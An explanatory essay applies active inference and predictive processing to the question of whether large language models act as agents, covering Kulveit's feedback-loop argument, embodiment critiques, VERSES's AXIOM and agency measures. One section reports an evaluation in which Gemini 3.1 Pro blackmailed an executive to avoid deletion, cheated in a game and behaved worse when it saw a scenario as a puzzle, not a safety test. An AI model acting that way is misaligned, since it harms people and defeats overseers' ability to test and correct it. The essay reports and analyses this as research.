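# Predictive processing and active inference as frameworks for understanding the agency of large language models

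## How active inference explains perception and action

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed since the 2000s. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and moves the body to make some of those predictions come true. Large language models also learn by predicting, though they predict text. A theory that derives action from prediction might therefore help settle whether these models are agents, meaning systems that act on the world in pursuit of goals, or could become agents. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that current models already come close to being agents.

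### Three claims that often travel together

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. Deeper layers of the brain send predictions towards the senses, and only the mismatch between prediction and input travels back. This reverses the main direction of signals in an older account from cognitive science, in which they flow inwards from the eye and each layer extracts something more abstract.

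In active inference, an agent also reduces prediction error through movement, by changing the world to fit its predictions. The free energy principle is the more general mathematical claim that any system that persists can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to organelles, cells, organisms and societies.

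Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the other two. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems, told Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that predictive processing is now fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, while active inference has both strong proponents and doubters. He was unsure about the most ambitious versions, and critics ask whether any observation could count against them.

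### Surprise and free energy

The mathematics starts from a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Here, s is the hidden state of the world and o is what the agent observes. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. "Surprise" in this technical sense means improbability under the model, not a feeling.

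Surprise is hard to compute directly, because p(o) is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, and a realistic model has far too many. The agent therefore works with an approximate belief about the hidden state, q(s). "Belief" here means only a probabilistic representation of something unknown, as *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* points out. Variational free energy is then

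F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the exact Bayesian posterior p(s|o). It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than surprise and equals it only when the belief matches the posterior.

In this form the formula looks useless, since it contains the very answer that the agent is trying to find. But the same quantity has a second form, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* sets beside the first:

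F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The agent has access to every quantity here. The first term is complexity, which measures how far the observation has moved the belief. The second is accuracy, the average under q of the log probability of the observation. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) read it as a version of Occam's razor, in which the agent should explain the data well and change its beliefs no more than that requires.

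For example, suppose that rain has a prior probability of 0.2, and that the pavement is wet with probability 0.9 if it has rained and 0.1 if it has not. You see that the pavement is wet. If you keep your old belief of 0.2, complexity is zero, but the belief explains the wet pavement badly, and F is 1.863 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). Bayes' rule raises the probability of rain to 0.692. Complexity rises to 0.566, inaccuracy falls to 0.781, and F falls to 1.347. Becoming certain that it rained would overcorrect and raise F to 1.715.

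Revising beliefs cannot reduce free energy below 1.347, which is the surprise of a wet pavement under this model (−ln 0.26, where 0.26 is the probability the model gave it). Going lower requires a different observation. A dry pavement has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.301, and a person can act to get that observation by sweeping the water away and looking again.

However, if the sweeper keeps using the same model, she will infer from the dry pavement that it probably has not rained, with the probability of rain falling to 0.027. She can avoid this mistake only if her model includes her own actions among the causes of what she sees.

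### Where the goals come from

Dry pavement did better in the example only because it is more common. A farmer in a drought would want wet pavement, and nothing in the formula so far represents that preference. Worse, an agent that cared only about predictability would do best to stop looking, because watching the pavement produces 0.573 nats of surprise on average, while a drawn curtain that always looks the same produces none.

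Critics ask why organisms that minimise surprise do not find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this objection, known as the dark-room problem, in a 2012 dialogue, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replied that surprise exists only relative to a model. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing environment finds the dark room surprising and leaves, while cave-dwelling species, which evolved to expect darkness, remain. Thornton objected that if the theorist may assume whatever expectations fit the behaviour, the principle becomes true by definition. Friston's reply does solve the dark-room problem, but it explains behaviour mostly by the animal's expectations, so we also need to know where those expectations come from.

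Active inference represents goals as prior preferences, which are expectations that the agent acts to fulfil. Body temperature is the standard example. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes a person as "surprised", in the technical sense, to find their body at 35°C. If the expectation of a normal temperature were an ordinary belief, the person would revise it and come to expect 35°C. The literature calls it a fixed prior because it does not change in response to such evidence. The person instead acts to raise their temperature, by shivering or finding a coat.

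According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, some preferences of this kind are innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, and experience shapes others. Kulveit guesses that evolution fixed only a few. DNA can't hold enough information to specify a career, but it can probably hold enough to specify that an animal should eat, mate and stay intact. Learning adds the rest. For example, a person who has learned that she usually wears a jacket at ten degrees expects to be wearing one when she goes out, and this expectation makes her pick one up.

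Reaching for a cup shows how an expectation becomes a movement. I may predict that in a few seconds I will be holding the cup. The prediction is false for now, and I could remove the error by giving up the prediction. Instead, the brain assumes that I will be holding the cup and infers the most likely positions of the arm on the way there. Lower levels work out how far each muscle fibre should contract, and the muscles contract until the mismatch is gone. Planning also works backwards from the goal. Murray-Smith and colleagues explain that the agent assumes it reached its goal and infers which actions would most probably have led there.

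Filan objected that a single error signal seems to blur a distinction philosophers usually make between beliefs, which should change to fit the world, and desires, which should make the world change. He asked why a system that aims to see a hand holding a cup wouldn't just look at a photograph of one. Kulveit answered that the difference lies at the edge of the body, where muscles can move to cancel an error but photoreceptors cannot. He granted that a good enough illusion would fool the system. In the rubber-hand experiments, for example, experimenters touch a rubber hand that a person can see in time with the person's own hidden hand, and the person begins to treat the rubber hand as theirs. Kulveit also thought the blurring was partly real, because people are prone to wishful thinking, as we should expect if the brain uses the same machinery to expect and to want.

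### Planning and curiosity

Free energy depends on an observation that the agent already has, so it cannot rank futures. For that, active inference uses expected free energy, a score for possible actions that combines how far the outcomes match preferences with how much the agent expects to learn. For a policy π, meaning a sequence of actions,

G(π) = − (expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

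and the agent favours policies with a low G. Parr and colleagues describe this as an additional move, beyond what the free energy principle gives directly.

Looking at the pavement gives you 0.248 nats of information about the rain on average, while looking at the curtain gives you none. If you like both sights equally, you would go to the window to minimize expected free energy, but stay behind the curtain to minimize surprise alone. Friston and colleagues conclude that being intelligent partly means being curious.

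The agent's curiosity depends on its model. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines a common class of models in which observations are a linear function of the hidden state plus Gaussian noise. When the noise is the same in every state, the information term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. It can affect the choice when some states give less noisy observations than others. Even when the information and preference terms both vary between policies, they can favour different ones. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that an agent may get closer to its preferences by learning less.

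The theory is appealing because perception and action both result from one process of inference, but *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) observes that existing methods for computing the score usually rely on purpose-built procedures such as tree search.

Active inference is still producing detailed models in neuroscience. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) simulated a task in which monkeys steer a cursor through a maze with a joystick. Earlier recordings had shown that before the monkey moves, neurons for the first, second and third steps of the plan are all active together. The model infers all three steps at once from the start and the goal, and its simulated neurons show the same pattern. Because the recordings came before the model, the match makes inference a plausible mechanism for planning but doesn't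 rule out others.

### The boundary between agent and world

The theory defines the boundary between an agent and its environment as a Markov blanket, the set of sensory and active states that form the only route by which the inside and outside of a system influence each other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for networks of probabilities. Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) uses it to divide the world into external, sensory, internal and active states. External states affect sensory states, which affect internal states. Internal states affect active states, which in turn affect external states.

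*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of a bacterium, whose surroundings are the external states and whose blanket includes the cell membrane and the flagella it uses to swim. The action-perception loop is one pass through the four sets of states, in which a system acts, observes the result and updates itself. The definition is statistical, so it does not require a membrane or a biological body.

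### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and largest stage of training, developers train it on a vast amount of text that it does not choose, much of it from the internet. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is exactly surprise as defined above. For example, if the model gave the token a probability of 0.26, the loss is 1.347 nats. Because the model computes this probability directly, this stage does not need free energy as a substitute for surprise.

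Developers then train the model on feedback. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) distinguishes instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's preferences between outputs. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a program can check. These stages turn a system that continues any text into one that usually answers as a helpful assistant would.

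The weights normally stay fixed in deployment. The model produces probabilities for the next token, a program picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text, so its output becomes part of its input. Developers also connect models to tools and let them work as agents, such as with ReAct, which mixes action tokens into the model's written reasoning. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) acknowledges such methods but maintains that language models lack actions in the formal sense of neuroscience, because they have no separate controller that computes an action and signals it to the part that makes predictions.

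People who study language models disagree about what the first stage of training produces. Emily Bender and her co-authors called the models "stochastic parrots", which string words together without any model of the world. The simulator view, popularized among AI safety researchers by the pseudonymous writer Janus, holds instead that to predict text well, a model has to learn something about whatever produced it, including the people who wrote it and the world they were describing. Given the opening of a courtroom transcript, it can continue as the lawyer or the witness would without being either. On this view, a language model imitates the processes that produce text but does not itself act on the world, and Kulveit and colleagues reject the claim that it does not act.

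## The argument that a language model acts through its text

Kulveit first set out the argument with Rose Hadshar in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (April 2023), some months before the paper. They borrow Plato's image of people who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. They place a language model in a second cave, where its only input is the conversation of the people in the first. Over time, more of that conversation mentions the model, and the model produces more of it. They ask whether the model would learn to recognise its own words, and what would happen if it did.

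### Training as perception

The first step in the argument is to restate the simulator view in terms of active inference. The trained network is the generative model, the training text is its sensory input, and the loss on each token is its surprise. Training changes the model to fit the observations, as perception and learning do in active inference. Kulveit and colleagues add that researchers in both fields have shown this process to be a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

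Kulveit and Hadshar found hardly any deep difference between a simulator and a generative model. The differences are in what people assume about the rest of the system. The simulator view leaves out action and has nothing like fixed priors. Active inference also assumes that the system keeps learning while it acts, but developers train a language model before deploying it.

The concepts of active inference apply only loosely to language models. Free energy adds nothing to the ordinary training loss, because a language model can compute its surprise directly. To make the concept useful, we would have to posit hidden states, such as who wrote a passage and whether it is fiction, and show that the network's internal activity represents a probability distribution over them. Most models in active inference are designed to have internal states that encode such a distribution. A language model outputs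 probabilities, but a system can do that without holding probabilistic beliefs about the causes of its input. Expected free energy also has no counterpart in the first stage of training, because the model does not choose what it reads. The central idea of predictive processing still applies, which is that a system can learn about the world by reducing prediction error.

### How text reaches the world

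Kulveit and colleagues treat a model's outputs as the active states of its Markov blanket and name four ways these outputs affect the world. People publish the model's text on web pages, users carry out plans they asked it for, other software takes its output as input, and people learn concepts from it that they use elsewhere. On this view, every token in a conversation is a tiny action, and together these actions change the public text on which developers train later models.

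A language model doesn't need a robot body to act through its text. The argument relies on Simon McGregor's distinction between having a tangible body and being physically situated, which means interacting with some part of the physical universe. A language model is embodied only in the second sense.

This shows that language models have effects, but not that they act. A popular textbook also changes how people talk and what later authors write, but it isn't an agent. An agent in active inference also has to observe the results of its actions. Kulveit and colleagues write that language models mostly cannot yet perceive the impact of their actions, and see this as the main remaining difference from an active inference agent.

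### The loop within a run and the loop through training

Filan pointed out to Kulveit that the action-perception loop is in one sense already complete, because a model reads its own output. If a chatbot asks which version of a program you have, its question also leads to a new observation, your answer. An agent with tools can do much more. For example, it can run a program, read the error message, correct the code and run the program again.

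Kulveit agreed that this closes the loop while the model runs, but he compared it to short-term memory that is never stored, since the next conversation starts from the same weights. He also speculated that a model that learned nearly everything without acting would later struggle to understand causality deeply.

In the loop within a run, the candidate for agency is one copy of a model together with its context. In the loop through training, one model acts and its successor learns, so the agent would have to be the whole lineage of models. Kulveit and colleagues therefore require successive models to be similar enough to identify with one another. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the loop closes in the world outside the AI, and an important part of that world is the company that chooses the training data.

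### How far the loop through training has closed

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three routes by which a model's outputs could return to training: published text, user conversations and continuous online learning. They call a route tighter if it takes less time, if the new model keeps more of the old one's weights, and if the interaction makes up more of the training data.

Published text is the least direct way for a language model to act through what it writes, and such text has spread quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After correcting for the errors of AI detectors, it estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1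 points a year after that.

The share of a new model's training text that comes from older models may be lower than 24%, because developers filter what they collect. AI text is also rarest on the most widely linked sites, where it makes up 11.6% of pages, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. The 24% estimate combines the output of every company's models, so each model's own share is smaller.

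User conversations can give more direct feedback, because a company can fine-tune the next version of a model on people's responses to the current one. Some companies train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. They say little about what share of the training data these conversations make up, so outsiders can't tell how strong the feedback is.

Continuous online learning, in which each exchange updates the weights directly, is still far from standard. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of truly continual learning among the main differences between current generative AI and living organisms. It also notes that developers typically introduce autonomous action only in the later stages of training.

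Those later stages do contain a fast loop. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the environment responds, and the training procedure updates the weights. Kulveit and colleagues count this as only a minimal version of the loop they mean, because nothing the model does after deployment feeds back. Developers also have safety reasons to keep this loop away from the outside world. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access.

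Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to tighten the feedback loop between a model's outputs and its training. But the fastest such loop in current training rewards success at tasks rather than accurate prediction. If models become more like agents as a result, it will be more because developers trained them to be than because they minimize prediction error.

### What the authors expect of language models

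If training is a kind of perception, a model should learn a good deal about the world just by learning to predict text. Kulveit and colleagues cite early evidence that it does. Proponents of the simulator view expect this too, so the evidence counts against the "stochastic parrot" account but doesn't favour active inference over the simulator view.

Their explanation of hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, is more distinctive. A person senses the world from one body in one place, and the resulting prediction errors keep the brain's guesses close to reality. Kulveit and colleagues ask us to imagine overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between different years, settings and speakers. If we heard that a woman had drawn her sword and threatened the heretics, we couldn't tell whether this was medieval history, a fantasy tale or a video game. Invented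 worlds would seem as real as the actual one to a system that learned only from such fragments.

The model also receives its own output in the same form as everything else in its context. If it invents an expert, it uses that expert as evidence in predicting the text that follows. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people experience their own actions as coming from outside. They suggest presenting training documents in a more systematic order and distinguishing the model's text from the user's. Chat formats already mark whose turn it is, but within its own turn a model still builds on what it has just written.

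Kulveit and colleagues also expect models to become more self-aware as the loop tightens, in the functional sense of having information about oneself and one's place in the world. If your only sensory input came from dozens of security cameras and you had to find yourself on the screens, knowing your hair colour would help, but waving a hand would work much better. Filan suggested that you could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that you could find yourself without acting, but thought such methods were slower and less reliable.

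Kulveit saw early signs of this in models from other companies that called themselves ChatGPT, presumably because the web contained so much text about it. These models had learned from text about language models but misidentified themselves. A model that had recognised the effects of its own actions should not make that mistake.

### Whether understanding needs a body

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, object in *Generating meaning* (2024) that language models lack the kind of learning that gives words their meaning. They agree that brains and generative AI both use generative models. But an organism's model has to control the interactions that keep the organism alive, so it must capture how actions change what the organism senses. An animal constantly tests its model by intervening in the world. They think that genuine understanding depends on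 learning through action in this way, and that the passive models of generative AI lack it.

In their 2026 article, Pezzulo and colleagues also argue that humans and AI systems for robots often acquire language and action in opposite orders. Grid cells in the brain give an animal a coordinate system for finding its way, and they can be active before it has explored anything. Movement then aligns this system with the animal's surroundings. The same circuits seem to support navigation in abstract spaces, such as the pitch of a sound or the popularity of fictional characters. In humans, language develops on top of these models of physical and abstract spaces. Developers of AI for robots often start with a language model and add vision and action.

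Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as the loop tightens. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston partly support this reply in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025). They describe the training of current models as almost entirely passive, but they accept that systems without bodies could learn through interaction. For example, a digital sports coach could predict players' performance and learn from experience which advice helps most. If this is the right kind of learning, a system must test its predictions by acting, but it can do so without a body.

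The reply is weaker against the other half of the objection, which is about what matters to the system. An animal cares about the results of its actions because some results would kill it. A tighter loop would give a language model more evidence about the effects of its outputs, but no reason to prefer one effect to another.

*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) proposes that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own norm, so that information would mean something to the agent and not only to its users. The paper considers the objection that a program built this way might model autonomy without having it, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. The proposal also presupposes preferences, because expected free energy depends on them.

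### How a pull on the world could arise

Kulveit and Hadshar think a model could push the world in a particular direction even if nobody gave it a goal. Once the loop closes, they expect the model to pull the world towards its own predictions. They label this part of their argument speculative, but call the claim that a model can affect the world "borderline obvious".

Any pull must come from selection across generations of models, so it can't work the way reaching for a cup does. During the first stage of training, the text already exists, and the calculation that adjusts the weights does not cover how the model's outputs might affect future text. That training run would therefore not reward a model for making the web easier to predict.

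Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of a computation inside a model that produces a great way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from ChatGPT, and it gets into papers and blogs. Developers train the next model on this text. If the next model has or discovers the same computation, training reinforces that computation because it predicts the new text well. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that none of this requires the model to want anything.

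Suppose people explain the formula in two ways, A and B, and A appears in 10% of passages. If a model learns this proportion and also uses A 10% of the time, its text will leave the proportions unchanged, however much it adds, unless people copy one explanation more than the other. Now suppose fine-tuning has made the model use A 90% of the time, and the model writes a quarter of the passages in the next training set. The share of A rises to 30%, and the model's average surprise at which explanation appears falls from 2.083 to 1.643 nats, so the world has moved towards the model's predictions.

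However, the new text is harder to predict than the old. The lowest average surprise any model could achieve has risen from 0.325 to 0.611 nats. A model's habits can therefore spread without making the world more predictable for its successor.

Fine-tuning favoured A, but prediction alone did not. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, readers favoured it too, by repeating an explanation they found helpful. The method of choosing tokens can also have an effect. If the program always picked the most likely explanation, B would rise from 90% to 92.5%, and the text would become more uniform.

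Something like this may be happening already. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study by researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University, which found that AI had written all or part of about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025, and that its text was making the web more uniform and more cheerful. We would expect both changes if models write in a narrower and more cheerful style than people do. The study shows that models affect the text on the web, but not that training has selected them for doing so.

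### Where a model's preferences would come from

A system pulls consistently in one direction only if something favours some outcomes over others. In active inference, prior preferences do this. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, an organism's predictions depend on its history and on the need for its future sensations to stay within their normal range. A language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language.

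Kulveit conceded to Filan that the first stage of training produces nothing equivalent to fixed priors. In later stages, developers try to add them by training the model to predict the words of a helpful assistant. Because the model outputs its predictions, it then behaves like one. Filan doubted that these priors are deeply embedded, since people could remove the safety training of very large models for less than $100. Kulveit agreed that they seemed shallow. Humans build their model of the world around needs present from the start, whereas developers try to add priors after the model has been built.

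*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, tries to define goals without a separate set of preferences. Its author defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor believes them. For example, if I believe I will pick up a glass of water, I will pick it up. Believing I will be hydrated also helps make that belief true, but being hydrated is a result, not an action. The author therefore limits actions to the smallest set of such beliefs that separates the predictor's other beliefs from its means of acting, as a Markov blanket would.

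A goal is then a belief that the predictor considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" meets both conditions. "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it does not depend on what I do. "I will freeze" does depend on what I do, but it is not a goal because I think it is unlikely.

This definition includes too much. A runner may expect sore legs tomorrow, and the soreness depends on her running, but it is not her goal. The definition also excludes ambitions that seem unlikely at first, as the author admits, because most Olympic medallists probably did not expect a medal when they started. The author suggests that such people are strongly biased towards believing they will win, and that their other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adapt to this bias. But the bias is itself a fixed prior, and we still need to know where it comes from.

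For language models, the author's answer is later training and the instructions developers put in the prompt. The post cites an experiment in which an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the description of the assistant's identity affected its choice about as much as changing its goal.

The post's main example comes from *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers studied their company's model Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran it 400 times on tasks that conflicted with ethical considerations, such as completing patient records when some of the data was missing, 60 times on a number-guessing game in which it could cheat, and 100 times on a story in which an AI could avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. A second model classified Gemini's reasoning by whether it recognised the scenario as artificial and what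 it took the scenario to be. Gemini behaved unethically less often when its reasoning raised the possibility of a trap or a safety test, and more often when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation. In one run, Gemini called the prompt "a clear AI safety sandbox" but still sent the blackmail email.

According to the July post, Gemini still behaved unethically about 25% of the time when it thought it was being evaluated. The author read this figure from a chart because Google DeepMind's text does not give the rates. The post attributes the behavior to Gemini having no stable preference between blackmail and deletion. On this account, Gemini works out which world best fits the prompt and then writes a coherent continuation, and blackmail seems to fit a story that supplies both a threat of deletion and blackmail material.

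But an agent with stable preferences would also behave differently in a game, because nobody gets hurt in a game. The only misbehaviour that stable preferences can't easily explain is in scenarios Gemini recognised as safety tests. Google DeepMind's researchers found Gemini's reasoning in those cases confused, and suggested that it often gets carried away by the puzzle. They had no direct evidence that Gemini's view of a scenario caused its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same scenarios. These models also generate text by predicting tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why Gemini behaved differently.

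## The proposal to build agents on active inference instead

Gemini's behaviour is hard to interpret partly because nobody wrote its preferences down. An engineer who builds an agent on active inference has to specify the agent's preferences, or how it will learn them, along with its model of the world and its rule for choosing actions. Friston and colleagues propose building AI this way in a white paper first published in 2022. All of them held positions at the research lab of VERSES, a company that planned to sell such systems. The white paper is a design programme for the next decade and contains little analysis of language models.

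### Evidence for one's own model

Friston and colleagues define intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a generative model of the world one senses. In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the data, so gathering evidence means reducing surprise. Suppose a fish models itself as living in water. Sensing water is evidence for that model, and if the fish is stranded, it can restore the evidence only by getting back into the water.

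Friston and colleagues apply this definition to everything "from rocks to rockstars", though they add that rocks are not agents. They also accept that the theory doesn't specify how a particular system should maximise evidence, so an engineer has to make further design choices.

Friston and colleagues' main choice is to give the system explicit beliefs, so that its parts exchange probability distributions and not just best guesses. A robot that receives only the message "the door is open" has no way to decide whether to check, but it can decide if the message includes a probability of 0.6. They want the system to track noise in its measurements, ambiguity about what it is seeing (a duck or a rabbit?) and doubt about its own model (what do rabbits look like?). Finding exact beliefs usually takes too much computation, so the system would approximate them by minimising variational free energy.

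They also want the system to be curious, as it would be if it chose actions to minimize expected free energy. They suggest that AI will be closer to genuine intelligence when it asks us questions unprompted. Chatbots now do this routinely, so a better test is whether they ask the questions whose answers they need.

### Networks that share beliefs

Friston and colleagues expect the most advanced AI to be a network of people and machines. They imagine someone locked in a large dark room who feels a tail, then several legs, then a trunk, and concludes that the room contains an elephant. Six people spread around the room would reach that conclusion faster by reporting what they feel, but only if they share a language and a model in which trunks and tails belong to elephants.

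Machines would need something similar, so the white paper calls for a common modelling language. Each message would give a belief, its subject and its source. A working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was developing open standards of this sort, with addresses based on location in space.

The origin of a message matters because the same evidence could otherwise be counted twice. If two agents start from even odds and each independently becomes 80% confident that there is an elephant, together they should be 94% confident. If one of them was only repeating the other, they should still be 80% confident.

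Friston and colleagues contrast this with adding "more data, parameters, or layers" to a single model. They think scaling alone leaves out explicit uncertainty, curiosity and the ability to take another agent's perspective. They also object that it produces systems outsiders can't inspect, whereas an auditor could query an explicit model and trace its inferences. These were reasonable complaints about the AI of 2022, but they don't show that scaling can't supply the missing abilities. A large model may learn to represent its uncertainty without anyone designing it to. The argument about inspection is stronger, because making a network larger doesn't make it easier to inspect.

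Proponents also argue that simpler models save energy, since physics sets a minimum amount of energy needed to change a belief. But today's chips use so much more than this minimum that the argument gives little reason to prefer one method of learning over another.

The white paper ends with a timetable:

| Stage | What the system does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Maps inputs to outputs, like the AI of the time | Already reached |
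| Sentient | Acts on beliefs, seeking both information and preferred outcomes | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Takes the perspective of users and other AI systems | 2 years |
| Shared | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other systems | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means "responsive to sensory impressions", not conscious. Friston and colleagues equate the sophisticated stage with artificial general intelligence and the shared stage roughly with superintelligence. All the deadlines except the last have passed, even counting from the revised version of January 2024.

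### What VERSES built

The company's most detailed public result is a game-playing agent called AXIOM, which its researchers and their academic colleagues describe in *AXIOM* (2025). The agent groups the pixels of each frame into objects, sorts the objects into types and learns a set of simple motions, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left. From an object's type, its nearest neighbour and the player's action, it predicts the next motion and the reward that will follow. If nothing in the model explains a new frame well, AXIOM adds a component, and it later merges redundant components. It updates its beliefs after every frame and does not use the gradient-based training of neural networks.

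The researchers tested AXIOM on ten simple games for 10,000 steps each. They report that it scored higher and learned faster than popular deep reinforcement learning systems, which train neural networks to maximise reward. According to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Investor presentation summary*, the company told investors that its system played 60% better than Google DeepMind's top models and learned seven times faster, and that the firm Soothsayer Analytics had validated this in June 2025.

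VERSES had a commercial interest in these numbers, and its researchers designed the games. In every game, single-coloured objects move along continuous paths and interact only occasionally. AXIOM has these regularities built in, while the systems it was compared with have to learn them. The result is good evidence that correct assumptions reduce the data needed for learning, but much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody knows which assumptions are correct. The researchers acknowledge that they have not used AXIOM on the complicated control problems common in reinforcement learning.

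VERSES also sold Genius, a product meant to make predictions and decisions for businesses. In VERSES AI's *VERSES monthly newsletter June 2025* (2025), the chief executive described the company's mission as intelligence for 100 billion devices instead of a few $100 billion data centres. VERSES AI advertised that Genius had outperformed the language model DeepSeek R1 at the code-breaking game Mastermind. Beating a language model at Mastermind is not a demanding test, because Donald Knuth showed in the 1970s that a simple program can always solve the standard version in five guesses or fewer.

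VERSES AI (2026) announced on June 18 that it would end all its AI research and development, and that Friston had resigned as chief science officer. Its board cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of its products and how long it would take to earn revenue. Quartr lists quarterly revenue of $417,932 in a report from April. The company's failure doesn't refute the theory, but AXIOM fits only the sentient stage of the timetable, and the company was supposed to build the rest.

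### Measuring agency in a maze

Active inference could still be useful for measuring agency, even if other methods produce better agents. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, again including Friston, propose such a measure in *Active Inference* (2026). Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, they define an agent as a system whose actions come from its own beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and can be explained by an observer in those terms. An active inference agent meets this definition more or less by construction, because its designer writes the beliefs and preferences into it.

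To get a number, they use empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's next action gives it over what it will observe:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

Here, I(A; O) is the mutual information between the action A and the next observation O, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. If each action leads to a different observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. Actions with the same effect count as one.

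The agent is in a T-shaped maze and can go left, right or down. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an electric shock is on the other side. An agent that enters either side cannot leave, so it will keep observing the same thing whatever it does. Going down leads to a cue that shows where the cheese is.

At the start, left and right both offer a 50% chance of cheese and a 50% chance of a shock, so they count as one action. Going to the cue counts as another, which makes empowerment log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In a trap, nothing the agent does makes a difference, so empowerment is 0. After the agent has seen the cue, each of the three actions has a different predictable result, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploration increases empowerment, and they label the three cases intermediate, low and high agency.

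This study tests a toy agent, not a language model. The researchers also set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the maze, so it didn't have to learn how the maze works. All three numbers describe the same agent in different places. A prisoner has less control over what happens next than a free person does, but we wouldn't usually call the prisoner less of an agent.

Empowerment also depends heavily on what counts as an observation. In a widely used software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. The same problem would be severe for a language model, because it reads its own output and every token it could produce leads to a different next input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its empowerment over the text would be 16.6 bits, whether it was pursuing a goal or producing gibberish.

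Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations that the agent has preferences about. To measure a language model's agency this way, we would first have to know its preferences, which people disagree about. Also, if the measure considers only choices the agent would really make, an agent that loves cheese scores 0 throughout, because it always makes the same choice.

They also conclude that, in AI governance, only physical constraints can control agents with no empowerment, while highly empowered agents require controls that work through their preferences. The experiment doesn't test this, because the maze contains no controls of either kind.

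### Language models that choose their questions

A hybrid design proposed in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) keeps the language model and adds an explicit rule for gathering information. Users rarely specify everything they want, so an agent can either guess or use tokens on a question, a search or a tool. The proposed agent keeps a probability distribution over what the user might want, predicts how each possible question would change it, and asks only if the expected benefit justifies the tokens.

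Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four always leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit. A question that splits them one and seven might settle the matter at once, but the chance is only one in eight. Otherwise seven candidates remain, or 2.807 bits. The expected gain is

3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.807) = 0.54 bits

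Splitting eight candidates evenly always finds the target in three questions, while asking about them one at a time takes 4.375 on average. If the agent values a bit of information at 40 tokens and a question uses 30, an even split is worth asking about, but a question about just one of the eight candidates is not.

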